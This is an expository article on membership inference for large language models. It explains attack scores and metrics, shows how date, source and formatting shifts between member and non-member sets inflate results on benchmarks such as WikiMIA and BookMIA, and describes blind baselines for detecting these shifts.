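# Confounds in Membership Inference Evaluations for Large Language Models

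## What a membership test measures and how it is scored

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. For a large language model, the record is a text, such as a news article, a page of a novel, or a question from a benchmark exam. Privacy researchers use membership tests to measure what a model leaks about its training data, rights holders use them to look for their books, and evaluators use them to check whether benchmark questions were in the training data. Researchers first posed the problem for medical datasets, where knowing that a person is in the data can itself be a privacy breach, and Shokri and colleagues extended it to machine learning in 2017. Because the technique comes from computer security, any method for it is called an *attack*, even when an auditor runs it.

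### The task

The model being tested is the *target model*, M. A text is a *member* if it was in M's training data and a *non-member* if it was not. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) defines an excerpt as a member if its sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) occurs unbroken in at least one training document. Under this definition, a training text with one word changed is formally a non-member.

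An attack assigns the text x a score s(x; M) and compares it with a threshold λ:

predict "member" if s(x; M) ≥ λ, and "non-member" otherwise.

In *Min-K%++*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) state the task in this form and assume that the attacker can read the probabilities M gives to tokens but not M's weights, which they call grey-box access. Most attacks on language models work under this assumption. Probes need more access because they are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

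### Scores that use the target model's probabilities

Let x have N tokens, and let pₜ be the probability that M gives to the t-th token after processing the ones before it. The average token loss is

L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log pₜ.

Training lowers this quantity on the training texts, so the oldest score, from Yeom and colleagues in 2018, is s(x) = −L(x). (Every formula here is signed so that a higher score means "more likely a member"; papers often print the reverse.) But some texts are easy for any model. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, point out that short or repetitive sentences get high probabilities whether or not the model trained on them, and that this largely outweighs the effect of training. Most later scores are attempts to correct for a text's own difficulty.

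One correction, from 2021, uses a general-purpose file compressor:

s(x) = −L(x) / zlib(x),

where zlib(x) is the compressed length of the text. Repetitive text compresses well, the denominator shrinks, and the text loses the advantage that its repetitiveness gave it. With L as a per-token average, the quotient also depends on length: a longer text gets a score nearer to zero and so looks more like a member. Anyone using it should compare texts of similar length.

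Another correction compares the loss with that under a second language model, a *reference model*: s(x) = L(x; M_ref) − L(x; M). How well this works depends on how suitable the reference model is. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several and found most of them poor, partly because a good reference model should be trained on the same kind of data as M but not on the same texts, and models trained on web crawls share many texts.

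Mattern and colleagues avoid the second model by altering the text. They let BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, replace a word in x and so produce n near-copies x̃₁…x̃ₙ, and they score

s(x) = (1/n) Σ L(x̃ᵢ) − L(x).

A text and its neighbours should be about equally plausible as English. If M assigns the original a much higher probability than its neighbours, it probably trained on the original. The experiments used 100 neighbours per text, each with one word swapped.

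Min-K% instead scores a text using only its least likely tokens. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, hypothesize that an unfamiliar text contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that a training text contains fewer of them. Their score is the mean of log pₜ over the k% of tokens with the lowest pₜ. They chose k = 20 after a small sweep, so the score for a 100-token text is an average over 20 tokens.

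Min-K%++ normalizes each token before averaging:

zₜ = (log pₜ − μₜ) / σₜ,

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary at that position, weighted by M's own probabilities. The score is the mean of the lowest k% of the zₜ. Take a token with probability 0.2. If the other 0.8 is spread evenly over nine alternatives, the token is the model's top choice and zₜ is +2. If all of the 0.8 sits on one rival, zₜ is −2. Min-K% would treat the two cases alike. Zhang and colleagues argue that training tends to make a text's tokens local peaks of this sort, and they derive the claim for continuous data before carrying it over to tokens, where it is more of an analogy than a proof.

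*RECALL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts a prefix P of known non-members in front of the text x and takes the ratio of log-likelihoods with and without the prefix, LL(x | P) / LL(x). Both log-likelihoods are negative, so a high ratio means that the prefix made the text harder to predict. The paper observed a stronger effect for members.

### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio

All these scores compare a text with something other than itself. A shadow model permits a more direct comparison. The evaluator trains it, in the same way as the target, on data whose membership the evaluator knows. Shokri and colleagues introduced the idea, and the best-known form is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built for image classifiers. For one record x it runs as follows:

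1. Train many shadow models on random samples of data, some samples including x and some not.
2. Record the score of x under each model. For classifiers this is usually the confidence p in the right answer, rescaled to log(p/(1 − p)) so that the values look roughly Gaussian.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on x, and another to the rest. That takes four numbers: μᵢₙ, σᵢₙ, μₒᵤₜ, σₒᵤₜ.
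4. Compute the score s of x under the target model, and take the ratio of the two densities at that point:

Λ(x) = 𝒩(s; μᵢₙ, σᵢₙ²) / 𝒩(s; μₒᵤₜ, σₒᵤₜ²).

A large Λ favours membership. LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, it is the best possible test at any given false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test, since it reduces a whole model to one number and assumes that number follows a bell curve. But it does judge each text on its own scale, which is useful because a loss of 2.0 may be low for a legal contract and high for a nursery rhyme.

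This full version, "online" LiRA, requires a lot of computation because it needs models trained on every record under test, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes. An "offline" version requires less because it trains only models without x. As *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes it, the offline version finds the probability that a model trained without x would score at least as high as the target did, and declares x a member when that probability is below the acceptable false-positive rate.

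Shi and colleagues dismissed shadow models for language-model pretraining because outsiders do not know the training distribution and could not afford the training runs if they did. That is right for an outside auditor of a commercial model, but not in every setting. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled LiRA to GPT-2-style models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, training reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, though with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. Mattern and colleagues also use the name LiRA, but for the much weaker comparison with a single reference model.

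### AUC, and the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate

The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't require a threshold. The *TPR at a fixed FPR* (true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate) is the share of members that pass when the threshold λ is set to let a stated share of non-members, often 1% or 5%, pass as members.

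Suppose an auditor has five member texts ("in") and five non-member texts ("out"), and two attacks rank all ten from most to least member-like. The first attack ranks them by loss, shown beside each text.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | in 1.8 | out 2.0 | in 2.1 | out 2.4 | in 2.6 | out 2.9 | in 3.0 | out 3.3 | in 3.4 | out 3.7 |
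| Other attack | out | out | in | in | in | in | in | out | out | out |

Under the loss attack, the five members, from highest-ranked to lowest, rank ahead of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 non-members. That makes 15 correctly ordered pairs out of 25 member/non-member pairs, an AUC of 0.60. Under the other attack, each member ranks ahead of three non-members, which also gives 15 pairs and an AUC of 0.60. The two attacks differ when only one false positive out of five is allowed, an FPR of 20%. The loss attack can set its threshold just above the text with loss 2.4 and catch two members, a TPR of 40%. The other attack ranks two non-members above every member, so it catches none.

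Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. On an image classifier, the loss attack guessed right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members because it was good at recognizing non-members, but at an FPR of 0.1% it detected 0% of members. They conclude that privacy attacks should be judged by the low-FPR end of the curve rather than by averages such as AUC. The case for this is at least as strong when the attack is used to support an accusation of copying. An auditor who checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 are members, with a TPR of 40% at an FPR of 1%, will flag 40 members and 99 non-members.

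Sample size limits the precision of both numbers. With five non-members, the FPR can only be a multiple of 20%. Measuring a 1% FPR takes at least 100 non-members, and with exactly 100 it depends on a single text. With five texts on each side, the AUC of a score unrelated to membership varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the 0.60 above is not evidence that the score detects membership. With 400 texts on each side, the standard deviation falls to about 0.02.

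### Why the two sets must come from the same distribution

Sampling error shrinks with more texts. A difference between the two sets does not, and none of the metrics can reveal it. A text's score reflects two things, how easy the text is and what training on it changed, so the gap between the average member and the average non-member is roughly

(effect of training) + (difference in ease between the two sets).

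An AUC measures membership only if the second term is zero, and what guarantees that is drawing members and non-members from the same distribution. Then any rule that looks at the text alone, however clever, has an expected AUC of 0.5, because the texts carry no information about which set they belong to. (A classifier that tries anyway, without consulting the target model, is a blind baseline.)

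Carlini and colleagues describe the classical evaluation as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some distribution, trains a model on it, and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the attacker either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same distribution, and the attacker must say which it is. Meeus and colleagues distinguish two ways to run such a randomized experiment. The experimenter can fix the record and train many models, randomly including it in their training sets, or fix the model and draw the records at random. Mattern and colleagues took the second approach, splitting news summaries, tweets and Wikipedia excerpts into halves and fine-tuning GPT-2 on one half of each.

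The corrected scores are designed to remove the effect of a text's difficulty, but they still need matched sets. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested this on OLMo 2, a family of language models whose training data is public. They first chose members and non-members to match in wording and, where the data allowed, in date and quality, until a blind baseline performed at chance. On these sets, the old zlib score had the best AUC, 0.68 averaged over kinds of data and model sizes, while Min-K% reached 0.66 and Min-K%++ 0.56. Then they kept the same models and non-members but replaced the matched members with randomly sampled ones. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the plain loss rose by 0.29 while that of zlib fell by 0.31, and the largest change for any score was 0.42. The corrections change how a score responds to a mismatch, and even the direction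 of the error is unpredictable.

### Post-hoc sets

Language-model researchers largely gave up the randomized experiment because training a frontier model several hundred times is impractical and most developers no longer disclose their training data. They turned to *post-hoc sets*, which are members and non-members assembled without randomization after a model's release, based on informed guesses about its training data. The members are usually old texts from a source that developers are known to use, and the non-members are texts from the same source that appeared after training ended. Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA this way in 2023 from Wikipedia pages about events. They argued that the labels were accurate because a model cannot have trained on an account of something that had not happened yet. This is a fair defence of the non-member labels, but accurate labels do not make the two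 sets comparable.

Testing on post-hoc sets spread anyway. Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attack methods in 2024 alone, most of them tested on such sets. *Gap-K%* (2026), a method related to Min-K%, still reports results on WikiMIA, alongside a benchmark with a random split.

Xie and colleagues' results for Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the public text collection called the Pile, show how much this choice matters. On 32-token excerpts from WikiMIA, their score reached an AUC of 0.916. On Wikipedia text from the Pile, with members from its training split and non-members from its held-out split, it reached only 0.540. The AUC of the plain loss fell from 0.636 to 0.528. The held-out test used longer texts and removed the non-members that overlapped most with the training data, both of which should, if anything, have made detection easier. Xie and colleagues wrote that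 this second benchmark "deviates from the standard membership inference setting" because it minimizes distribution shift, but the standard setting originally had no shift.

### What counts as a confound

A *confound* in a membership test is anything, other than the model having trained on that exact text, that separates members from non-members or changes the score. One kind is distribution shift, a systematic difference between members and non-members, such as in their dates, that would exist even if nobody had trained a model on either. Shift can raise or lower an AUC, but in post-hoc sets it has mostly produced successes that a blind baseline can match.

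The other kind is partial exposure of the non-members, which randomization does not remove. A held-out news story may quote the same press release as a story in the training data. Duan and colleagues measured what share of a text's seven-word sequences also occur in the Pile's training split. The average was 32.5% for held-out Wikipedia texts and 76.9% for held-out GitHub code. Such texts are non-members, but the model has trained on a good part of their content. Their scores rise towards those of the members, and the AUC falls towards 0.5. A low AUC can therefore mean either that training left little trace or that the model had already seen parts of the non-members.

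## How dates, sources and formatting separate the two sets

Anyone judging a membership test should start with how its authors collected each set, before looking at the attack or its score. When members and non-members come from different years, different downloads or different processing, some feature of the text usually records the difference, and a blind baseline can find it. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed this for eight published evaluation sets. For each one they built a simple rule or word-based classifier that uses only the text, and each time it beat the best attack that anyone had reported. The table lists the seven sets that test language models. (RedPajama is a public training collection, and arXiv is the preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science.)

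| Set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | event pages from 2023 on | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | 50 books that ChatGPT had memorized | 50 books first published in 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Pile articles, up to March 2020 | articles created from August 2023 on | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
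| Temporal arXiv | Pile papers from before July 2020 | papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | all arXiv papers in RedPajama | papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | papers from February 2023 | papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | books in the library before February 2019 | books that joined it later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

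An attack that scores lower than such a rule may still detect some signal from the model, but its score on that set is not evidence that it does.

### WikiMIA and the years in the text

WikiMIA has the widest gap between attack and blind baseline because its pages describe events and are full of dates. Shi and colleagues found 394 usable pages created after 1 January 2023 and drew another 394 at random from older pages, leaving at least six years between the two sets. Meeus and colleagues trained a classifier only on word counts and reached an AUC of 0.988 on 32-token excerpts and 0.994 on 128-token excerpts. Its most predictive words included "2014", "2022" and "2023". Min-K%++, the best attack in the table, had an AUC of 0.839, which is worse than even a rule that only checks the dates in an excerpt against the cutoff.

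Using recent events keeps the non-member labels reliable, but it also makes the non-members easy to recognize, because a text that could not have been written before 2023 usually contains details that date it to 2023 or later.

### How a date shift enters a model's score

Attacks such as Min-K% don't look for years, but a difference in dates still helps them because it affects token probabilities. A model whose training data ended in 2020 gives a low probability to the name of a politician who became known in 2022, to the title of a new law, and to "2023" where its training texts mostly had earlier years. Such tokens raise the loss of texts about the later period. A page from 2015 that happened to be left out of the training data has few of these tokens, because the model learned the people and events of 2015 from thousands of other texts, so the page scores much like a member. The attack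 has therefore separated two periods, which on a set like WikiMIA is indistinguishable from separating members from non-members.

A single unfamiliar name can shift an excerpt's membership score. Suppose a 30-token excerpt contains a two-token name that is new to the model, and each of those two tokens has a log-probability of −10, where a familiar name's tokens would have had −6. The average loss rises by 8/30, or about 0.27. Min-K% with k = 20 changes more because it averages over only the six least likely tokens. If the name's two tokens are among those six in either case, the score falls by 8/6, or about 1.33.

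Duan and colleagues built the two "temporal" sets in the table to measure this effect. On ordinary held-out Wikipedia text from the Pile, none of their five attacks on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had an AUC above 0.58. They then replaced only the non-members, with articles created from August 2023 on. The AUC of the plain loss rose from 0.516 to 0.680, that of Min-K% from 0.517 to 0.719, and that of the reference-model score from 0.579 to 0.796. The model and the members were unchanged, so these increases came from the new non-members. The shift is milder than WikiMIA's, since an article created in 2023 may be about a much older subject.

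The reference-model score gained the most, which is surprising because it is meant to correct for difficulty. Duan and colleagues suspect that the dates of the reference model's training data are responsible. That data included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, so the new articles probably raised the reference model's loss less than Pythia's. When that happens, the difference between the two losses partly reflects the date of the text. If the reference model's data were as old as the target's, both losses would rise on a new article and the difference would stay roughly the same. An evaluator who uses a reference model therefore needs to check the dates of its training data as well as those of the two sets.

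Some of the increase comes from lower overlap with the training data. The new articles have an average seven-word overlap of only 13.9%, compared with 32.5% for the held-out articles. (In one place the paper gives 39.3% for the held-out articles, which is its arXiv figure.) Replacing the held-out articles therefore also removed non-members that the model had partly seen, which alone should make members easier to detect.

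The arXiv experiment helps to separate the two causes. Duan and colleagues kept the members fixed and drew non-members from seven different months between August 2020 and June 2023. Attacks generally did better with later months, and the AUC rose from 0.723 for the first month to 0.795 for the last. Meanwhile, the overlap with the training data fell only from 22.7% to 20.5%. Duan and colleagues consider this drop too small to explain the rise, and point instead to new research topics, dates, references and terminology.

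The first step in this series is the largest, though. The best AUC was 0.555 when the non-members were held-out arXiv papers, and 0.723 when they were papers from just one month after the cutoff. One reason is that the members date from all the years before July 2020, so the typical gap between members and non-members is much longer than a month. Another may be that Duan and colleagues downloaded and converted the new papers themselves, through a different arXiv interface from the one the Pile's builders used. They believed the two routes were equivalent, and they may be right, but any difference in the conversion would also have separated the sets.

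A date shift does practical harm when an auditor uses the shifted set to choose a threshold, because the false positive rate can then be much higher than intended. Duan and colleagues set thresholds that misclassified 1% of the new Wikipedia articles as members, then applied them to held-out articles from the members' own period. Depending on the attack, 7.5% to 10.3% of these articles were misclassified as members. With thresholds set on the June 2023 non-members, the attacks misclassified 5.5% to 9.4% of the arXiv papers.

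### Books: BookMIA and Project Gutenberg

The blind AUC on BookMIA is above 0.9, even though novels rarely state the year. Meeus and colleagues trained a word-count classifier that reached an AUC of 0.937. They found that it relied on "upon" and the fragments "didn", "wasn" and "hadn", which remain when software splits a contraction at the apostrophe. They attribute this to a change in style between the older and newer books, such as whether a book uses "did not" or "didn't".

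The blind classifier could have done well by recognizing books from their characters' names, because Shi and colleagues cut 100 passages from each book and a random split puts passages from the same novel into both the training and the test data. Das and colleagues repeated their test, keeping each author's books on one side of the split. The AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, so names had contributed, but most of the advantage over chance remained.

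BookMIA's members are also more famous than its non-members. Earlier research had found that ChatGPT had memorized the members, and memorized books tend to be widely quoted online. Even if an attack detected training on the members, that would not show that it can detect training on an ordinary novel.

Shi and colleagues used BookMIA to choose a threshold for Min-K% and applied it to 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a collection of books in the Pile. They cut each book into passages and counted how many the threshold flagged as GPT-3 training data. In nearly 90% of the books, it flagged more than half of the passages, which they took as strong evidence that GPT-3 had trained on Books3. But the Pile dates from 2020, so every book in it is older than BookMIA's non-members, which were published in 2023. A threshold that separates older prose from newer prose would flag most of these books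 whether or not GPT-3 had trained on them. The result therefore can't establish that GPT-3 trained on Books3, though it may well have. The test lacks a control group of equally old and equally well-known books that were certainly not in the training data, and such books are hard to find for a closed model.

The Project Gutenberg set is more instructive because Meeus, Jain, Rei and de Montjoye tried to remove the problem with dates when they built it for *Did the Neurons Read Your Book?* (2023). Project Gutenberg is an online library of out-of-copyright books. The members were books that a research corpus had copied from the library by February 2019 and that later went into RedPajama. The non-members were books that volunteers added to the library after that date. The researchers kept only books first published between 1850 and 1910, which gave the two sets similar distributions of publication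 years.

They had not matched the books by the date each one joined Project Gutenberg. The library adds its own preface to each book, and at some point it changed the preface's format. Links to the web version of a book used to end in ".htm", but for later additions they end in ".html". Das and colleagues searched the first 1,000 characters of each book for short word sequences like these and detected 55.1% of members at a 1% FPR, about three times as many as the best attack. Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on the full text of the books, and its most useful words were "gutenberg", "ebook", "online" and "http".

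To remove the prefaces, Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, but the AUC fell only to 0.889. The predictive words were then old spellings such as "mediæval" and racial terms such as "colored", which are less common in the books added to the library later. Das and colleagues also ran their search on the text of the books without any formatting, and still detected 16.6% of members at a 1% FPR, just short of the attack's 18.8%. Perhaps volunteers choose different books today, or transcribe them differently. In either case, matching the sets on one date left the other free to vary, so an evaluator needs to check when a text was written, when it entered the source, and when it was downloaded and processed.

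Processing alone can make the two sets distinguishable. In LAION-MI, a membership inference dataset for image models, the non-members' captions were machine-translated into English to match the members' English captions. The translation model could not produce certain characters, such as the non-breaking space. A blind search for short character sequences detected 8.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best membership inference attack.

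### Narrowing the gap: arXiv and Stack Exchange

Another response to a date shift is to bring the two sets closer together in time. Meeus and his co-authors tried this in the same 2023 paper by taking their arXiv non-members from March 2023, the first month after RedPajama's papers end. This recent cutoff helped little because the members were all the arXiv papers in RedPajama, many of them far older and some by decades, and a full paper's bibliography reveals its approximate date. Das and colleagues extracted the years from the citation commands in each paper's source file and labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives, while the best attack identified 5.9% at a 1% false positive rate.

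Meeus's group later restricted the members as well, to February 2023. The attack and the blind baseline then both fall close to the 1% that guessing would give, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The 0.2-point difference between them is too small to mean much. The vocabulary of the two sets still differs. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March and ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, had its submission deadline on 8 March. The blind score is low despite this difference because these words identify non-members, which doesn't help find members at a low FPR, and the words that identify February papers ("pre-registered", "speaker-dependent") are much weaker signals. The shift could still help an attack that had to recognize non-members.

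The one-month window also limits the results to papers from February 2023, so an auditor can learn little from them about papers from 2015.

Another option is to use text that contains fewer dates. ArXivMIA uses only the abstracts of arXiv papers, from before and after early 2024, and abstracts rarely mention a year. Meeus and colleagues still measured an AUC of 0.596 from word counts, with "training" and "github" among the predictive words, presumably because machine learning takes up a growing share of the archive. They measured 0.612 on StackMIA, which contains Stack Exchange posts from before and after early 2023. The predictive words there, such as "magnetic", "people" and "surface", seem to reflect differences in topic. Full arXiv papers gave a higher AUC of 0.690, with years again among the best predictors.

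Removing the dates makes the shift smaller, but it doesn't bring the blind score down to 0.5. The classifier behind these AUCs was deliberately crude and counted single words, so the true differences between the sets may be larger. Meeus and colleagues point out that, besides testing new attacks, researchers have used post-hoc sets to judge whether watermarking protects training texts and whether a model has successfully "unlearned" a text. If the attack's score depends on dates, it will keep separating the two sets even after a perfect unlearning, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

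### The successors of WikiMIA

By the end of 2024 these criticisms were public and the shift in WikiMIA was well known, but researchers kept building sets on the same plan because WikiMIA goes out of date. Once developers train on data from 2023, its non-members may be members, and developers of closed models do not publish lists of training texts that researchers could use to replace them. When Yi and Li (2026) ran the experiments for *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, the oldest version of Google's Gemini they could still use had training data up to June 2024, so it had probably trained on non-members from the benchmark's previous update.

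Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe that update, WikiMIA-24, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. Its members are still Wikipedia articles from before 2017, but its non-members are now articles from after 1 March 2024. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, and they say the new set probably has the same date shift as the original. They still used both sets because few others work for closed models.

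Yi and Li then built WikiMIA-25. Its members are events that entered Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are events from March to September 2025. Each update uses more recent non-members but keeps the members' date range, so the gap between them has grown from six years in the first WikiMIA to seven in WikiMIA-24 and more than eight in WikiMIA-25. If Duan and colleagues are right about the effect of the gap, attacks should appear to improve from one version to the next even when they do not.

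Yi and Li's results allow a rough test of this, because they ran the same model, Pythia-6.9B, on both the first WikiMIA and WikiMIA-25, with excerpts of the same length. The model hasn't changed since its release, and the members are about equally old. All eleven attacks that they report for both sets have a higher AUC on WikiMIA-25, which is what a widening date gap would produce. The AUC rises from 0.635 to 0.730 for plain loss, from 0.695 to 0.773 for Min-K%, and from 0.861 to 0.961 for RECALL. However, the WikiMIA-25 figures come from a single sample of 120 members and 120 non-members, and all the attacks scored the same texts, so the eleven increases are closer to one observation than to eleven independent ones.

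RECALL's score of 0.961 is particularly suspect because, in WikiMIA-25, its prefix consists of non-member pages about events of 2025. Such a prefix should make other text about 2025 easier to predict and help less with text about 2015. The attack would then be measuring how much a text resembles recent news. Yi and Li's method, SimMIA, uses a prefix in the same way. It repeatedly asks the model for the next word, checks how close the answers are to the real one, and compares the results with and without the prefix. On the first WikiMIA, its AUC was 0.701 with this comparison and 0.574 without it. When Yi and Li chose a separate prefix for every text, the AUC was 0.777 with the most similar non-members and 0.583 with the least similar. They interpret this as a better reading of the membership signal, but a detector of dates and topics would show the same pattern.

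A blind baseline on WikiMIA-25 would help to decide between the two accounts, but Yi and Li do not report one. The only limitation they discuss is the cost of sampling. On WikiMIA-25, a variant of SimMIA that counts exact matches reached an AUC of 0.902 against GPT-5-Chat, which is high for an attack that uses only the model's output. This score is weak evidence that the attack detects membership, because a word-count classifier reached 0.988 on the first WikiMIA, which has a smaller gap in dates.

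Hallinan and colleagues made the most serious attempt to fix these confounds. For WikiMIA-2024-Hard, they paired two versions of the opening summary of the same Wikipedia article, so both texts cover the same subject. The member is the version from the end of 2016, and the non-member is the current version of a page edited in 2024 or later. They kept only pairs whose versions differed substantially and were within 20% of each other in length, which left 1,000 pairs.

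The attack gives the model the first half of a text, collects 50 continuations, and measures how much of the real second half they reproduce. The table compares some of the attack's AUCs on the two sets. It also includes Min-K% for the only listed model whose probabilities are available.

| Model | Attack | WikiMIA-24 | WikiMIA-2024-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | reproduced text | 0.84 | 0.57 |
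| GPT-4o | reproduced text | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | reproduced text | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-65B | reproduced text | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-65B | Min-K% | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Dates and topics surely account for some of the large drops, but the new set changed other things too. The old and new versions of a summary may share whole sentences. A model trained on the old version would then have trained on part of the new one, which pushes the AUC towards 0.5. Some date shift probably remains as well, because a summary from 2024 may name a new mayor or give a newer census figure. Hallinan and colleagues report no blind baseline that would show how much.

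A bigger worry is that some labels may be wrong. To qualify, a page had to exist at the end of 2016 and have an edit from 2024 or later, but that edit didn't have to change the summary. Suppose editors rewrote a summary in 2018, and in 2024 somebody corrected a comma further down the page. WikiMIA-2024-Hard would label the 2016 summary a member and the 2018 summary a non-member. But a 2022 Wikipedia snapshot would contain the 2018 summary, so the non-member label would be wrong for a model trained on that snapshot. The member label would also be wrong unless the model had trained on a copy of the 2016 summary from another website.

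The number of affected pairs is unknown, but the error should be more common for models with later training data, since more of the new summaries were already online when they trained. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose data runs to late 2023, do have the lowest scores on the one attack run on all four models in the table. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer OpenAI models resist membership inference better. On WikiMIA-24, the same two models had the highest scores of the four, so that conclusion depends on which set one trusts. A stricter version of the set would keep only summaries that stayed the same from 2016 until the model's cutoff and changed afterwards. It would be much smaller, and its non-members would still be the newer texts.

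## Building and reading a baseline that never sees the model

Hallinan and colleagues published WikiMIA-2024-Hard without a blind baseline, although running one takes almost no compute. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) later ran one in *FiMMIA* and measured an AUC of 0.577, against 0.64 for the best attack on that set. Pairing old and new versions of the same article therefore did not remove all of the distribution shift. An evaluator can detect the remaining shift with a blind baseline before running any attack.

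Whatever method the baseline uses, it should be given exactly the text that the attack scores. For example, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a test that queries a language model on only the last seven tokens of each text, and the check for differences between the sets covers only those tokens.

### The date rule

The simplest method, from Das and colleagues, relies on the fact that a text rarely mentions a date later than its own writing.

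1. Extract every date from the text with a search pattern. Four-digit years are usually enough. For scientific papers, use the years in the citations.
2. Find the latest date.
3. Predict "member" if that date falls before the cutoff that separates the two sets, and "non-member" otherwise.

With a cutoff of 2023, this rule detected 52.3% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best attack detected 43.2%. Its false positives are new texts about old subjects, such as a 2024 page about a medieval battle that mentions no recent year.

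The evaluator also has to decide how to label a text that contains no date. Taken literally, the rule labels it a member because it mentions no date after the cutoff. On WikiMIA, this would correctly label nearly every member, since a page from before 2017 seldom mentions 2023, but it would also mislabel every undated non-member. The reported 52.3% suggests that Das and colleagues did not count undated texts as members. Ranking the texts is more informative than a yes-or-no rule because it gives an AUC and a TPR at several FPRs, rather than one TPR at one FPR. The evaluator can sort the texts by the latest year each mentions, oldest first, and place undated texts between those before the cutoff and those after it.

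The date rule suits encyclopedia pages, news and papers, but is of little use for novels or code. It needs no training, so it can't overfit and works even on a very small set.

### A bag-of-words classifier

A bag-of-words classifier represents each text by how often each word occurs in it and ignores the order. Meeus and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the votes of many small decision trees. Their settings make a good default:

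1. Take equal numbers of members and non-members, train on 80% of the texts and keep 20% for testing.
2. Count only words that appear in at least 5% of the training texts.
3. Train 500 trees with a maximum depth of 2 and at least 10 texts in each leaf. Each tree then asks at most two questions about a text, such as whether it contains "2023" and whether it contains "was".
4. Compute the AUC on the test texts. Repeat with new splits, five times in all, and report the mean and the standard deviation.
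5. List the words that contributed most to the predictions, because they usually reveal where the shift comes from.

The classifier must be tested on held-out texts, since some combination of words will always separate members from non-members among the texts it trained on, if only because each text is unique. On small sets, Das and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation instead of a few random splits. They divided the texts into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine, so every text was scored by a classifier that had not trained on it.

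Passages from the same book, or by the same author, must go on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the classifier can recognize a novel by its characters' names, as it partly did on BookMIA, and its AUC will be high even if the novels were assigned to the member and non-member sets at random.

Separating paired texts when splitting the data can also hide a shift. In a paired set such as WikiMIA-2024-Hard, each text has a near-copy with the opposite label. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the classifier learns the wrong label for the words they share, which lowers the AUC. Both versions of a page should therefore go into the same set.

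A bag-of-words baseline is the right choice for measuring an overall difference between the sets, which AUC summarizes. It needs at least a few hundred texts.

### Greedy selection of n-grams

A classifier that does well on average may still be poor at finding members when very few false positives are allowed. To find members under that limit, Das and colleagues search for individual n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that are common among members and rare among non-members.

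1. On 80% of the texts, list all n-grams of one to five words. For each one, compute the share of members that contain it, which is its TPR, and the share of non-members, which is its FPR.
2. Select the n-gram with the highest ratio of TPR to FPR.
3. Keep adding n-grams in this way until the texts that contain at least one of them include 1% of the non-members.
4. On the remaining 20%, predict "member" for every text that contains a selected n-gram. Report the FPR on these texts as well as the TPR, since it may no longer be 1%.

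Many n-grams will have a perfect ratio by luck. In a balanced set, an n-gram that occurs in only five texts has a 1 in 32 chance of occurring only in members. Among 100,000 such n-grams, about 3,100 would seem to identify members perfectly but fail on new texts. Requiring an n-gram to occur in at least ten texts reduces that chance to about 1 in 1,000. Recomputing the ratios on the texts not yet flagged also helps keep the search from selecting ten fragments of the same preface.

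This method suits any claim about a low FPR and is good at finding formatting differences. To find differences in encoding or punctuation, the evaluator can apply the same search to sequences of characters, as Das and colleagues did for image captions. No single method is best on every measure. On the Project Gutenberg books, greedy selection gave the highest TPR at a 1% FPR, but bag of words gave the highest AUC.

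### Stronger classifiers

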